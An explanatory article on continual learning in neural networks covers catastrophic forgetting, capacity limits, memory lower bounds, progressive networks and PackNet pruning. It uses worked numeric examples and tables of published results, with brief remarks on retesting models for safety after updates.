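# Growing and partitioning neural networks for continual learning: methods, limits and oversight

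## Why a network of fixed size runs out of room

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, usually without access to the earlier data. The model is nearly always a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training feeds the network examples, measures its error and shifts each weight a little to reduce that error. One round of training on new material is an update, which research papers usually call a task.

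The oldest difficulty in the field is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training on new data changes the weights they depended on. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, describe a trade-off between stability (retaining old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge). Forgetting also matters for safety testing, because a developer who has checked that a model refuses dangerous requests cannot assume that it still will after further training.

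A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the products. The first update trains it to output 2 for (1, 1) and leaves both weights at 1. The second trains it to output 3 for (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

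Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, produced the same failure in a real network. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled by a fixed rule, then trained it on the same digits under a different shuffle. Performance on the first version dropped as soon as the second round began and kept dropping with more training and more shuffles.

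### How protection fills a network

The crudest way to prevent forgetting is to stop the old weights from changing. Freezing both weights of the small model preserves its first answer but prevents it from learning the second. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested a milder version, a penalty that pulled every weight equally hard towards its old value. The network forgot much less, but it could not learn the second task properly. Their own method, elastic weight consolidation, pulls hardest on the weights that mattered most to the old task. This leaves more of the network free to learn, though every further task still adds constraints.

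A more efficient way to prevent forgetting is to let weights change only in combinations that cancel out on the old inputs. In the small model, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the answer for (1, 1) unchanged. Training restricted to such changes moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1), which gives 2 for the first input and 3 for the second, so nothing has been forgotten. Suppose a third update then requires the answer 5 on the input (0, 1), where the model now answers −1. Every change that would correct this also changes at least one of the two protected answers, so the third update cannot succeed.

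*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) applies this idea to each layer of a deep network. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W. If a later update adds ΔW to the matrix, and ΔW·x = 0 for every old input x, then (W + ΔW)·x = W·x, so the layer's output for old inputs stays the same. After each task, the method samples the layer's inputs and stores the few directions that account for most of them. During later training, it removes the part of each weight change that lies along the stored directions. A threshold sets how much of the old input these directions must cover (95% to 99% in the shuffled-digit test). A lower threshold leaves more room for new learning but allows more forgetting.

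The stored directions accumulate with each update. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers has 4,096 mutually perpendicular input directions. If each update reserves 64 new ones, half are gone after 32 updates and none remain after 64. If the layer is square, its almost 17 million weights all still work at that point, but the rule allows no further change to any of them. This is capacity exhaustion, in which too few weights or directions remain free for the network to learn a new update well. The calculation assumes that every direction is free at the start. A model that must keep what it has already learned from broad data starts with fewer free directions.

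Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives the same limit for a trainable output layer on top of fixed features. If there are d feature directions and each task occupies r of them, room runs out after d/r tasks. In his simulations, earlier tasks stayed intact beyond that point, and new tasks began to show error where the formula predicted. Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, calculate the limit for adapters, which are small trained additions to a frozen model. They estimate that a model 5,120 dimensions wide has room for about 80 non-overlapping tasks if each adapter writes to 64 directions. Yet they claim in their introduction that chains of such tasks can grow "indefinitely", which their own count does not support.

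How quickly a real network fills depends on how much the tasks have in common, because Saha and colleagues store only directions not already in the memory. In their experiments, five unrelated image datasets used 78% of the space, while twenty tasks drawn from a single image collection used 76% in the same type of network. The comparison is loose because the images and training schedules differed, but it suggests that an unrelated task can take up several times as much room as a related one. If each update to the 4,096-direction layer needed only 16 new directions, the layer would be full after 256 updates.

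A network can also run out of usable room before every direction is taken. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) reports experiments on a series of requests to remove knowledge from an image classifier, with each removal confined to unused directions. The free space shrank linearly for about 15 requests, then levelled off near 23 dimensions. From that point the removals stopped improving, but accuracy on the material to be kept held up, as intended, until the series passed 24 requests.

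Störk's analysis also explains why choosing directions more cleverly cannot always help. In his setting, forgetting equals ½·Δᵀ·Σ·Δ, where Δ is the change in the weights and Σ is a matrix recording which directions the old task uses and how strongly. Changes outside those directions cause no forgetting. When two tasks require different weights along the same direction, at least one of them must have some error. In one simulated conflict, unrestricted training raised the error on the old task by 13.94. Protecting the old task reduced that increase to practically zero but left an error of 13.94 on the new task.

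### Three meanings of capacity

Researchers use the word "capacity" for at least three different things, and a network can have plenty of one and little of another. The simplest is the parameter count, the number of weights. This count stays the same as the 4,096-direction layer runs out of free directions, so on its own it is a poor guide to whether the next update will succeed.

A network may also lose plasticity, the capacity to learn new tasks, even when none of its weights are frozen. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of two-way distinctions in sequence, such as cats against houses. Scores reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because each network was scored only on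 the task it had just practised. Resetting a tiny share of little-used units throughout training prevented the decline, so preserving plasticity need not require a bigger network.

Language models show the effect too, though more mildly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and regularly measured how fast a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned more slowly. The smallest declined after the first rotation, and an 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. In their fitted curve, the number of tasks before the decline begins is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size multiplies that number by about 1.8. The curve predicts that a billion-parameter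 model would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion words and word fragments of training text, but this extrapolates to three times the largest size they tested.

The third meaning is the ability to perform the old and new functions with a single setting of the weights. No setting of the two-weight model gives all three answers above, whatever the order of training. Larger networks can often hold more functions together than they learn through a protected sequence of updates. When Saha and colleagues trained one network on ten image tasks simultaneously, its accuracy averaged 79.6%, compared with 72.5% when it learned them in turn with protected directions. On five unrelated datasets, the gap was much smaller (91.5% against 91.2%). A network can also keep room to change after losing its learned functions. In *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026), the 36 directions that an enlargement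 had added to a model survived later training that destroyed what the model had learned.

### Isolation and growth

Two families of methods respond to the shortage. The first, parameter isolation, reserves particular weights for each update and then freezes them. The network stays the same size and the old weights stay unchanged, but every reservation leaves fewer weights for later updates. Chen, Wuerkaixi and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning without Isolation* that the set of protected weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks, which they consider impractical. Isolation also prevents later experience from improving an earlier skill. The second family, which protects directions, has both drawbacks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that these methods confine each new task to "successively smaller subspaces" and do worst when the inputs of different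 tasks overlap heavily.

Architectural growth adds new weights to a model for a new update. The two-weight model could gain a third input, with its own weight, that equals 1 during the third task and 0 otherwise. Setting that weight to 6 changes the wrong answer −1 to 5 and leaves the first two answers unchanged. However, the model is now larger, and it needs outside information about which task an input belongs to, called a task label, to set the third input to 1 or 0. Systems that grow often depend on such a label or on a component that guesses it.

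Saha and colleagues give a rough comparison of network size and accuracy after 20 image tasks, taking the figures for the growing designs from an earlier paper. A progressive network, which adds a new sub-network for every task, grew to 271% of its original size and averaged 50.8% accuracy. The smallest growing design reached 56.8% at 130% of its original size. Saha and colleagues' own fixed-size network scored 57.7%. Twenty separate networks, one per task, scored 61.0% at 2,000% of the size of a single network. On this small benchmark, adding capacity improved on the fixed-size network's accuracy only when every task had its own network. The case for growing rests on longer or more varied task sequences, which would fill a fixed network.

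### A lower bound on memory

All of these limits belong to particular methods, and a better method might escape them. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, asked how much memory any learner needs, whatever its design. Their learner visits a sequence of tasks once. During a task it may draw as many labelled examples as it likes, but only its memory, a fixed number of bits, carries over to the next. Weights, masks and stored examples all count towards that number. At the end the learner must produce a function that does well on every task. Four quantities matter:

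- k is the number of tasks.
- d measures the richness of the set of candidate rules. It is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination.
- b is the number of bits needed to write down one example.
- ε is the highest error rate allowed on any task.

They proved that for some sets of rules the learner needs on the order of kdb/ε bits. About d/ε examples are enough to learn one task, and each takes b bits, so this is roughly the memory needed to store a full training set for every task. In the worst case, no compression scheme does substantially better. This holds even though the proof assumes that a single rule fits all the tasks, and writing that rule down takes only about db bits. The learner needs the extra memory because it cannot determine, while working through the early tasks, which of their details a later task will make important.

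The proof relates the learner's memory to a game with three players. In the game's simplest form, Alice has a grid of k rows and d columns, with a secret number between 1 and kd in each cell. Each row is one task, and its numbers are examples labeled 1. Bob has the final task, which concerns only one of the rows. For each column of that row, he has a list of half the numbers that Alice did not put there, all labeled 0. Charlie is given one cell of Bob's row and one number, which is equally likely to be Alice's number or an entry from Bob's list for that cell, and must state its label. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob may then send one to Charlie. The players could win by using a continual learner. Alice would run it on her tasks and pass its memory to Bob, who would run it on his task and pass the result to Charlie. So if winning requires long messages, the learner requires a large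 memory.

Alice does not know which cell will matter, so if her message is much shorter than kd bits, it contains on average almost no information about that cell. Bob then cannot tell which of the numbers missing from his list is hers, and he can help Charlie only by describing the list itself, which also takes on the order of kd bits. At least one of the two messages therefore needs on the order of kd bits.

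The argument needs Charlie because he sees only what Bob writes down, which means Bob's final function has to fit in memory too. With only two players, Alice could send one short rule that fits all her tasks, and Bob could follow his own data where he has any and her rule everywhere else. His combined function would be correct but might be far too long to store. The full proof replaces the secret numbers with lines in a finite grid, which introduces the factor b, and packs more of these puzzles into each task, which introduces the factor 1/ε.

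Chen and colleagues read the result as a sign that "one essentially needs a new device for each task", which goes further than the theorem. They built the set of rules to be hard, and the bound shows only that such a set exists, not that photographs, languages or programming tasks behave like it. Related tasks may share most of what they need, as the 20 image tasks above appear to. The theorem also doesn't give the point at which a particular network is full, or require that extra memory take the form of new modules. Spare weights or a disk of saved examples would serve equally well. The theorem does rule out a universal method that learns arbitrary sequences of tasks in one pass with memory that hardly grows.

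### Going back to old data

A learner that may go through the sequence several times can use less memory. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs only about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, up to logarithmic factors. It produces one rough rule per pass, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and at the end the c rules vote. A majority of several fairly good rules is rarely wrong, so each rule may be much less accurate than the final answer. If each rule has error rate α, the combined error shrinks roughly like (2√α)^c. More passes therefore permit a larger α, and a less accurate rule needs a smaller sample in memory.

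For 1,000 tasks and an allowed error of 0.1, k/ε is 10,000. The factor multiplying db is then the square root of 10,000, or 100, with four passes, and the fourth root, or 10, with eight. The one-pass theorem covers only errors of 0.01 or less, so a direct comparison has to use an error in that range. At 0.01, one pass needs on the order of 100,000 · db, compared with about 316 · db for four passes and 18 · db for eight. These figures illustrate how the requirement scales, but they omit factors that can be large, so they are not estimates of the size of real systems.

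This makes replay an alternative to growing the network. Replay mixes old examples into the training on new ones, so that the weights can settle on values that suit both. Chen and colleagues think their positive result favours this approach, but the saving depends on the learner being able to revisit old tasks without using its own memory to store them. Any examples it does store count as memory, and in a single pass the lower bound applies to them in full. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already raised the related practical objection that the amount of stored material grows with the number of tasks. Replay suits developers who keep the old training data anyway, but it helps much less where privacy rules or contracts require deletion.

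Replay cannot add room to the network either. Trained on all three of its examples together, the two-weight model settles at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3 and answers 4, 1 and 3 where it should answer 2, 3 and 5, so every answer is wrong by 2. Replay also differs from isolation and growth in a way that matters for oversight, because it allows every weight to change. An old ability may survive on average while individual answers change, so a developer who relied on an earlier test would have to run it again.

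### How deployed models change

Much of this theory describes a kind of training that deployed models have largely avoided. Dohare and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers froze the weights of large language models before release, and usually incorporated substantial new data by training a new network from scratch on old and new data together. Adapters are a cheaper alternative. Das and Roy, of the investment firm Fidelity, describe systems that keep one frozen model in memory and swap small adapters in and out as the work changes. A third practice is to keep training a model while people use it. Baseten, a company that runs models for other firms, describes a service in which new versions of the weights arrive so often that a failed technical check, which would once have delayed a quarterly release, happens hourly. It treats each new version as "an experimental variant" and routes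 traffic to it to compare it with others. The checks it lists before that step test whether the new weights run correctly on its serving software, for example after compression or with very long inputs.

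## Progressive networks: a new column for every task

The most direct form of architectural growth gives each update a complete network of its own. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, call each network a column and connect every new column to all the earlier ones, so it can use what they have learned. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, names a 1998 system called CHILD as a precursor. CHILD added units as it learned and could still solve its first task after learning nine tasks.

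The usual way to reuse a trained network is finetuning, or continuing to train it on the new task. Finetuning works well when the tasks overlap, but it overwrites the old function. A developer can save a copy before each new task, but after several tasks it is not obvious which copy to start from. A progressive network avoids that choice because the new column can use all the earlier columns.

The developer trains an ordinary network, the first column, on the first task until it stops improving. The developer then freezes all its weights and adds a second column with random starting weights. Lateral connections carry the output of each layer in the first column to the next layer up in the second. Training on the second task changes only the new column and its lateral connections. For a third task, the developer freezes the second column too and adds a third that receives signals from both.

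### Why the old outputs cannot change

Rusu and colleagues define layer i of column k by the equation

h(k, i) = f( W(k, i) · h(k, i−1) + Σ U(k, j, i) · h(j, i−1) )

where the sum runs over every earlier column j < k. Here h(k, i) is the list of numbers that the layer outputs, W(k, i) holds the column's own weights, and U(k, j, i) holds the lateral weights from column j. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit in the old column outputs 2 and a unit in the new column outputs 1. With an own weight of 3 and a lateral weight of 0.5, the next unit in the new column outputs 3·1 + 0.5·2 = 4. Training may change the 3 and the 0.5, but neither has any part in producing the old column's 2. If the old feature is useless, training can move the lateral weight to zero.

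Progressive networks preserve old outputs exactly because the old weights are frozen and connections run only from old columns to new ones. If a new column also sent signals back to an old one, the old outputs would change even though the old weights stayed the same. By contrast, the direction-protecting methods of the previous section preserve old outputs only up to a chosen threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the old column's inputs stay consistent across tasks, a requirement for frozen modules that Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) point out in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*. A shared image encoder that kept training would break this condition. Users must also supply a task label, because each task has its own column and the network has no mechanism for choosing between them. As with parameter isolation, a later task cannot improve an old column.

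### Counting the weights

Suppose every column has n units in each layer. In any layer above the first, a column's own weights form one block of n² numbers, and each earlier column adds another block of lateral weights. Column k therefore has k blocks, and K columns have K(K+1)/2 in total. That makes 10 blocks for 4 columns, 55 for 10 and 5,050 for 100, of which 4,950 are lateral. With layers 4,096 units wide, 100 columns would have about 85 billion weights in each layer above the first, compared with 1.7 billion for 100 separate networks.

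In their experiments, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral connections with small networks called "adapters". These lateral adapters are unrelated to the LoRA adapters that developers attach to language models. Each one joins the outputs of all earlier columns into one long list, rescales it, and multiplies it by a projection matrix V to compress it to the width of a single column. It then applies a non-linear function and a second matrix, U. According to the paper, this keeps the number of lateral weights "in the same order as" the size of the first column.

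That is not true of ordinary, fully connected layers. U has n² weights regardless of the number of columns, but V takes (k−1)·n inputs and so has (k−1)·n² weights. Together they have k·n² weights, one n² block more than the plain connections they replace. For 100 columns, this raises the total from 5,050 blocks to 5,149.

The statement is closer to the truth for convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. In the Atari networks, the second layer has 12 feature maps and 4×4 filters, so each column has 12 · 12 · 16 = 2,304 weights of its own in that layer. Plain lateral connections into a fourth column would need 6,912 more. The lateral adapter's projection uses 1×1 filters, so if it compresses its input to 12 maps, the adapter needs only 2,736. By the hundredth column, the adapter would need 16,560, about seven times the column's own weights. According to the paper's own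 appendix, the number of parameters "grows quadratically".

### What the game experiments found

Rusu and colleagues tested the design with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They used three groups of tasks: altered versions of the video game Pong (flipped, zoomed, recoloured or noisy), Atari games, and a set of 3D mazes called Labyrinth. For the Atari games, they trained the early columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then added a column for one of 12 other games.

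The transfer score is a method's average reward over the whole of training, as a percentage of the average reward of a single new network trained only on the target task. Faster learning therefore raises the score, as does a better final result. Each figure comes from the best 3 of 25 runs with different settings, so the table shows how each method performs when well tuned.

| Method | Pong variants, mean / median | Atari, mean / median | Labyrinth, mean / median |
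|---|---|---|---|
| New network, target task only | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Finetuning, output layer only | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Finetuning, all layers | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, 2 columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, 3 columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | not tested |
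| Progressive, 4 columns | not tested | 141 / 116 | not tested |

The mean of 491% for Labyrinth is the least representative average because a few extreme scores pulled it up. The median is 115%, so at least half of the maze pairs gained 15% or less. The score is a ratio, so it can become very large when the comparison network hardly learns. Rusu and colleagues report that all methods learned the simple mazes quickly, while the baselines struggled on the harder ones.

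Progressive networks had only slightly higher medians than full finetuning, at 115% against 112% in Labyrinth and 112% against 110% on Atari with two columns. Their main advantage is that they matched finetuning without destroying what the network had already learned. Negative transfer was also less common than the averages suggest. Progressive networks showed positive transfer on 8 of the 12 Atari games and negative transfer on 2, whereas finetuning showed positive transfer on 5.

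In the row with a random first column, that column has learned nothing, yet adding it raised the mean to 134% on Pong and 185% in Labyrinth. Some of the benefit there must therefore come from the larger network, and only the rest from reusing knowledge. On Atari the random column gave no benefit.

No network in these experiments had more than four columns. The quadratic growth hardly matters at that size. The results also cannot show whether transfer keeps improving, or whether a new column can still learn well, when the new column receives signals from dozens of old ones.

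### Measuring what each column contributes

Because old and new features sit in separate columns, Rusu and colleagues could ask how much the network relied on each. Their measure, Average Fisher Sensitivity, starts from a single feature m in layer i of column k. They calculated how much a tiny change in that feature would alter the log-probability of the action taken, squared the result, and averaged it over the situations that the trained network meets while doing the new task. Calling this average F, the score is

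AFS(i, k, m) = F(i, k, m) / Σ F(i, k, m)

with the sum taken over all columns. If F is 3 for the old column and 1 for the new one, the old column gets 75% and the new one 25%. The features are first put on a common scale, so that a column doesn't appear important merely because its numbers are large. Summing over features gives a score for a column's whole layer.

As a check, they added random noise to one layer of one column and measured how much noise was needed to halve the game score. If a small amount was enough, the score depended heavily on that layer. On the Pong variants, this slower method gave very similar results.

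The scores were what one would expect from the games. When the network moved from normal to horizontally flipped Pong, it reused both of the old column's visual layers but had to relearn most of the next layer, which deals with where the ball and paddle are. For zoomed Pong, it kept the lowest visual layer and learned a new middle one. It had to learn some new low-level visual features when moving from clean to noisy Pong, but all the visual features carried over when it moved from noisy to clean.

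Across 72 three-column Atari networks, transfer was best when the new column combined old visual features with new ones. In the worst cases, the new column relied entirely on the old features. Rusu and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. Reusing old features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution, where it gets stuck. Or the old features may be just good enough to play with, so the program stops exploring before it finds a better strategy. Heavy reuse of an old column therefore doesn't show that the new one has learned its task well.

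The measure also showed unused capacity. As the number of columns rose from two to four, the networks relied on a smaller proportion of the old feature maps and depended less on the newest column's own features. Rusu and colleagues conclude that pruning many lateral connections could limit the quadratic growth, though they did not try it. Removing a whole old column is riskier, since later columns may depend on it.

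The averaging is a weakness for an auditor because a feature that affects behaviour only in rare situations can score close to zero, even if those situations matter most for safety.

### Longer sequences

In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise characters from 50 alphabets, one alphabet at a time. The progressive network ended with 108 million weights, 19 times the 5.68 million for 50 separate networks, and much of the excess was in the lateral adapters. That ratio is not far from the 25.5 that the block count gives for a layer with plain lateral connections. The progressive network was also slightly less accurate (86.5% against 88.3%), so the lateral connections brought no gain on these tasks.

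Saha and colleagues' figure of 271% after 20 tasks, cited in the previous section, is far lower, so the columns must have been much smaller than the original network. Twenty full-size columns would come to 2,000% even without lateral connections. The columns' small size may partly explain their low accuracy.

In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) trained several methods on sequences of tasks, showing them each training example only once. On 17 versions of the shuffled-digit test, with 60,000 training images each, a progressive network forgot nothing and averaged 93.5%. This was the best score among the continual methods and close to the 95.3% of a network trained on all the tasks together. On small photographs, with 2,500 images per task, it scored 59.2%, below the 62.3% of their own replay-based method. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the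 difference to how much a randomly initialised column has to learn from its own data. On two further sequences, with larger images and a larger network, the progressive network ran out of memory.

Old columns can also hinder learning. In *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, a 2020 paper on reusing parts of old networks, progressive networks used 3.4 times the memory and 4.7 times the computation of separate networks and reached almost the same accuracy (57% against 58%). They did poorly on a sequence whose last task had nothing in common with the earlier ones, apparently because every new module was connected to every irrelevant old one.

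A simpler method is to finetune the latest network on each new task and save a copy each time. This preserves old behaviour just as exactly, and the total size grows only in proportion to the number of tasks. Malagón and colleagues tried it on ten versions of the game Space Invaders, where the copies succeeded 99% of the time and the progressive network 71%, and on seven versions of Freeway, where the figures were 81% and 47%. These tests favour finetuning because versions of one game have a lot in common. On 20 robot-arm tasks, which differ more, the progressive network was slightly ahead (41% against 37%), and starting from the previous network slowed learning on average. Lateral connections therefore make most sense when nobody knows beforehand which old tasks will help.

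### Cheaper versions of the design

One remedy is to make the later columns small. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) trained a large first column to move a simulated robot arm to a target, then added a narrow column for the real arm. In the version with memory of earlier frames, the first column had 299,000 weights and the second had 37,000, including lateral connections. Simulated training took a day on a computing cluster, and they estimated that the same amount of practice on the real arm would take 53 days. The narrow column learned the real task in about four hours and scored 34 points, where a score above 30 counts as good. Finetuning scored lower, and networks trained from scratch on the real arm earned no reward. A small column suits this case because the second task is nearly the same as the first, but an unrelated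 task might need a full-size column.

Malagón and colleagues reduced the connections instead. In their design, CompoNet, a new module receives only the final outputs of earlier modules, not those of every layer. Each module has a fixed size, so the total grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and they calculate that more than 10,000 modules would fit on one 24-gigabyte graphics card. CompoNet scored 99% on Space Invaders and 94% on Freeway. However, a new module can no longer use earlier modules' intermediate visual features, the kind the Pong networks reused most. The earlier modules also still have to run. In theory the running time remains quadratic, though in measurements up to 300 tasks it rose much more slowly than for progressive networks.

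A third version keeps the connections between layers but uses fewer weights for each. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) replaces each lateral matrix of d² weights with the product of two narrow ones, which needs 2rd weights for a chosen small rank r. The layers are 400 units wide, so at rank 8, for example, a connection would take 6,400 weights instead of 160,000. The number of connections still grows quadratically, but at that rank a column's lateral weights would outnumber its own only once it had more than 25 predecessors. Each connection also has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that can reduce the influence of an unhelpful column.

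On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, this version succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for separate networks and 77.4% for the original design. The original's average is low mostly because it failed completely on two tasks. On the other ten it averaged 92.9%, compared with 90.7% for separate networks. Kushawaha and colleagues attribute the original's weaker results to signals from unrelated columns that it cannot switch off, which fits the interference found on image tasks. They also measure how much of a column's signal comes from earlier columns. The share was 80% for a real robot arm closing a box. This measure compares the sizes of the signals, whereas Average Fisher Sensitivity measures their effect on the action, so a high share does not necessarily mean a strong influence.

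Researchers still use the original equation when there are few tasks. *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots* (2026) applies it almost unchanged, adding a new sub-network for each configuration of the robot.

Schwarz and colleagues built a system that does not grow, staying at 659,000 weights however many tasks arrive. It has two columns, one for learning the current task and one for storing everything learned so far. After each task, the storage column is trained to imitate the learning column, while a form of elastic weight consolidation limits the damage to older skills. But the storage column's weights change with every update, so the system cannot guarantee that older skills are preserved exactly, as a progressive network can. After one pass through the 50 alphabets, its accuracy was 70.3%, 16 points below the progressive network. After five passes,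 it was 82.8%.

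## PackNet: packing several tasks into one network by pruning

PackNet lets a network of fixed size learn new tasks while preserving old skills exactly, until it runs out of spare weights. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) introduced the method in *PackNet*, building on pruning, which removes weights that contribute little to a trained network. Engineers had used pruning to make networks smaller, but Mallya and Lazebnik kept the full network and used the freed weights for the next task.

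Their main example is VGG-16, an image network with about 134 million weights below its output layer. It starts out trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In every layer, rank the weights by absolute size and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights, because accuracy drops when so many connections disappear at once.
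4. Freeze these surviving weights permanently.
5. Add an output layer for the next task and train the zeroed weights on it, with the frozen weights still switched on.
6. Prune, retrain and freeze again, but only among the newly trained weights. Record which task each weight belongs to, then repeat from step 5.

Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate this with a filter of 25 weights. Pruning 60% of them leaves 10 for the first task and frees 15. Training on the second task updates all 15, and pruning then frees the smallest 5. Training on a third task can update only those 5, although the filter uses all 25 weights for that task.

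Pruning and retraining change the network's answers, so PackNet preserves them exactly only from step 4 onward. A developer would have to test the pruned network, not the original.

### One number per weight

PackNet records the masks by storing, for each weight, the number of the first task that used it. This is enough because each task uses all the weights of the tasks before it, so a weight that the third task introduced is also on for the fourth and fifth. With N tasks, this takes log₂(N) bits per weight, rounded up, instead of the N bits needed to store a separate mask for every task. For eleven tasks, that is 4 bits instead of 11. With four tasks, the masks take 2 bits per 32-bit weight, which adds one sixteenth to the network's size, or about 34 MB on top of 537 MB.

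To run the second task, the system switches off every weight assigned to a later task. It therefore needs a task label, and it cannot run all the tasks in one pass. Suppose a unit receives −1 through its first-task weights and +3 through weights added for the second task. The unit turns negative sums into zero, so it should output 0 for the first task and 2 for the second. It cannot output both at once, and the system cannot work out the first task's value from the 2. Running four tasks on one image takes four passes, each with a different mask. In a progressive network, by contrast, running the newest column also produces the outputs of all the older ones.

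### How the free space shrinks

Pruning VGG-16 by 50% after ImageNet frees 67 million weights. If each added task then keeps a quarter of the weights it trains, 67 million × 0.75ⁿ weights remain free after n added tasks. Mallya and Lazebnik give the figures for the first two added tasks, and the later rows apply the same formula.

| Added task | Free before (millions) | Kept by the task (millions) | Free afterwards (millions) |
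|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 67.0 | 16.75 | 50.25 |
| 2nd | 50.25 | 12.6 | 37.7 |
| 3rd | 37.7 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| 5th | 21.2 | 5.3 | 15.9 |
| 10th | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The formula never reaches zero, and it falls below a single weight only after 63 added tasks. The network would be of little use long before that, since the tenth task keeps only a thirteenth as many weights as the first. As capacity runs out, learning gradually gets worse, with no definite point at which the network is full, so the developer has to decide how much error on a new task is too much.

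Heavier pruning slows the decline. If pruning removed 90% of each added task's weights, about 23 million weights would still be free after ten tasks. The resulting increase in error can be small. For a task added first, pruning 90% and retraining raised the error from 15.75% to 17.84% on car models and from 24.13% to 24.72% on bird species. A developer who expected exactly ten tasks could also give each an equal share of 6.7 million weights. But the number of tasks is often unknown, as *A Study on Efficiency in Continual Learning Inspired by Human Learning* (2020) points out.

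### Results on image tasks

Mallya and Lazebnik added three tasks to the ImageNet network: recognising bird species, car models and flowers. They compared PackNet with training only a new output layer for each task, training a separate network for each task, and Learning without Forgetting. This last, earlier method trains on the new task while keeping the network's old-task outputs on the new images close to what they were before. The table gives error rates, with PackNet's averaged over all six orders of the added tasks.

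| Method | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Flowers | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 28.42% | 36.76% | 56.42% | 20.50% | 562 MB |
| Learning without Forgetting | 39.23% | 30.42% | 22.97% | 15.21% | 562 MB |
| PackNet, first pruning 50% | 29.33% | 25.72% | 18.08% | 10.09% | 595 MB |
| PackNet, first pruning 75% | 30.87% | 24.95% | 15.75% | 9.75% | 595 MB |
| Separate networks | 28.42% | 22.57% | 13.97% | 8.65% | 2,173 MB |

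With the heavier first pruning, PackNet came within 2.4 points of separate networks on every added task and used just over a quarter of the storage. Training only the output layer also preserves ImageNet performance, but the resulting network misclassified more than half of the car images.

Under Learning without Forgetting, the ImageNet error rose with each added task and ended almost 11 points higher. PackNet's ImageNet error rose by 0.9 or 2.5 points during the first pruning and then stayed fixed. The developer can therefore measure the full increase in ImageNet error before adding any task, and prune less if it is too large.

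VGG-16 is known to have many redundant weights, so it is an easy case for pruning. The more compact ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 still lost less than half a percentage point on ImageNet after 50% pruning, and in most cases came within two points of separate networks on the added tasks. When the second task was a large one, Places365, with 1.8 million photographs of scenes, PackNet's error was 46.99%, compared with 46.35% for a separate network. None of these experiments added more than three tasks.

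### The order effect

The later a task is added, the higher its error. In Mallya and Lazebnik's experiments, the error on cars was 16.00% when that task came first, 18.34% when it came second and 19.91% when it came third. Moving a task from first to third raised its error by about 3 percentage points on average across the three datasets. Mallya and Lazebnik recommend adding the hardest or least related task first, which is possible only if the developer knows the tasks in advance.

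The number of weights that a task keeps cannot fully explain the effect. In the 90% pruning test, the car task was trained first, kept 6.7 million weights and had an error of 17.84%. When trained third, it kept 9.4 million weights but had a higher error. This may be partly because it had fewer weights to choose from during training. Another possible reason is that PackNet cannot switch off earlier tasks' weights, so the car task had to work around features trained for birds and flowers. Unrelated columns appeared to hinder progressive networks in a similar way.

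### What else has to stay fixed

Freezing the weights is not enough, because the tasks share other numbers too. One is the bias, a constant added to each unit's sum. Others belong to batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a unit's output x to

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the average and spread of x during training, and γ and β are learned. Suppose an old task gives x = 6, with μ = 4, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0. The result is 1. If training on new images moves μ to 5, the same input gives 0.5, although no weight has changed. Ordinary training updates μ and σ whenever data pass through the network, so blocking changes to the weights does not stop them from drifting.

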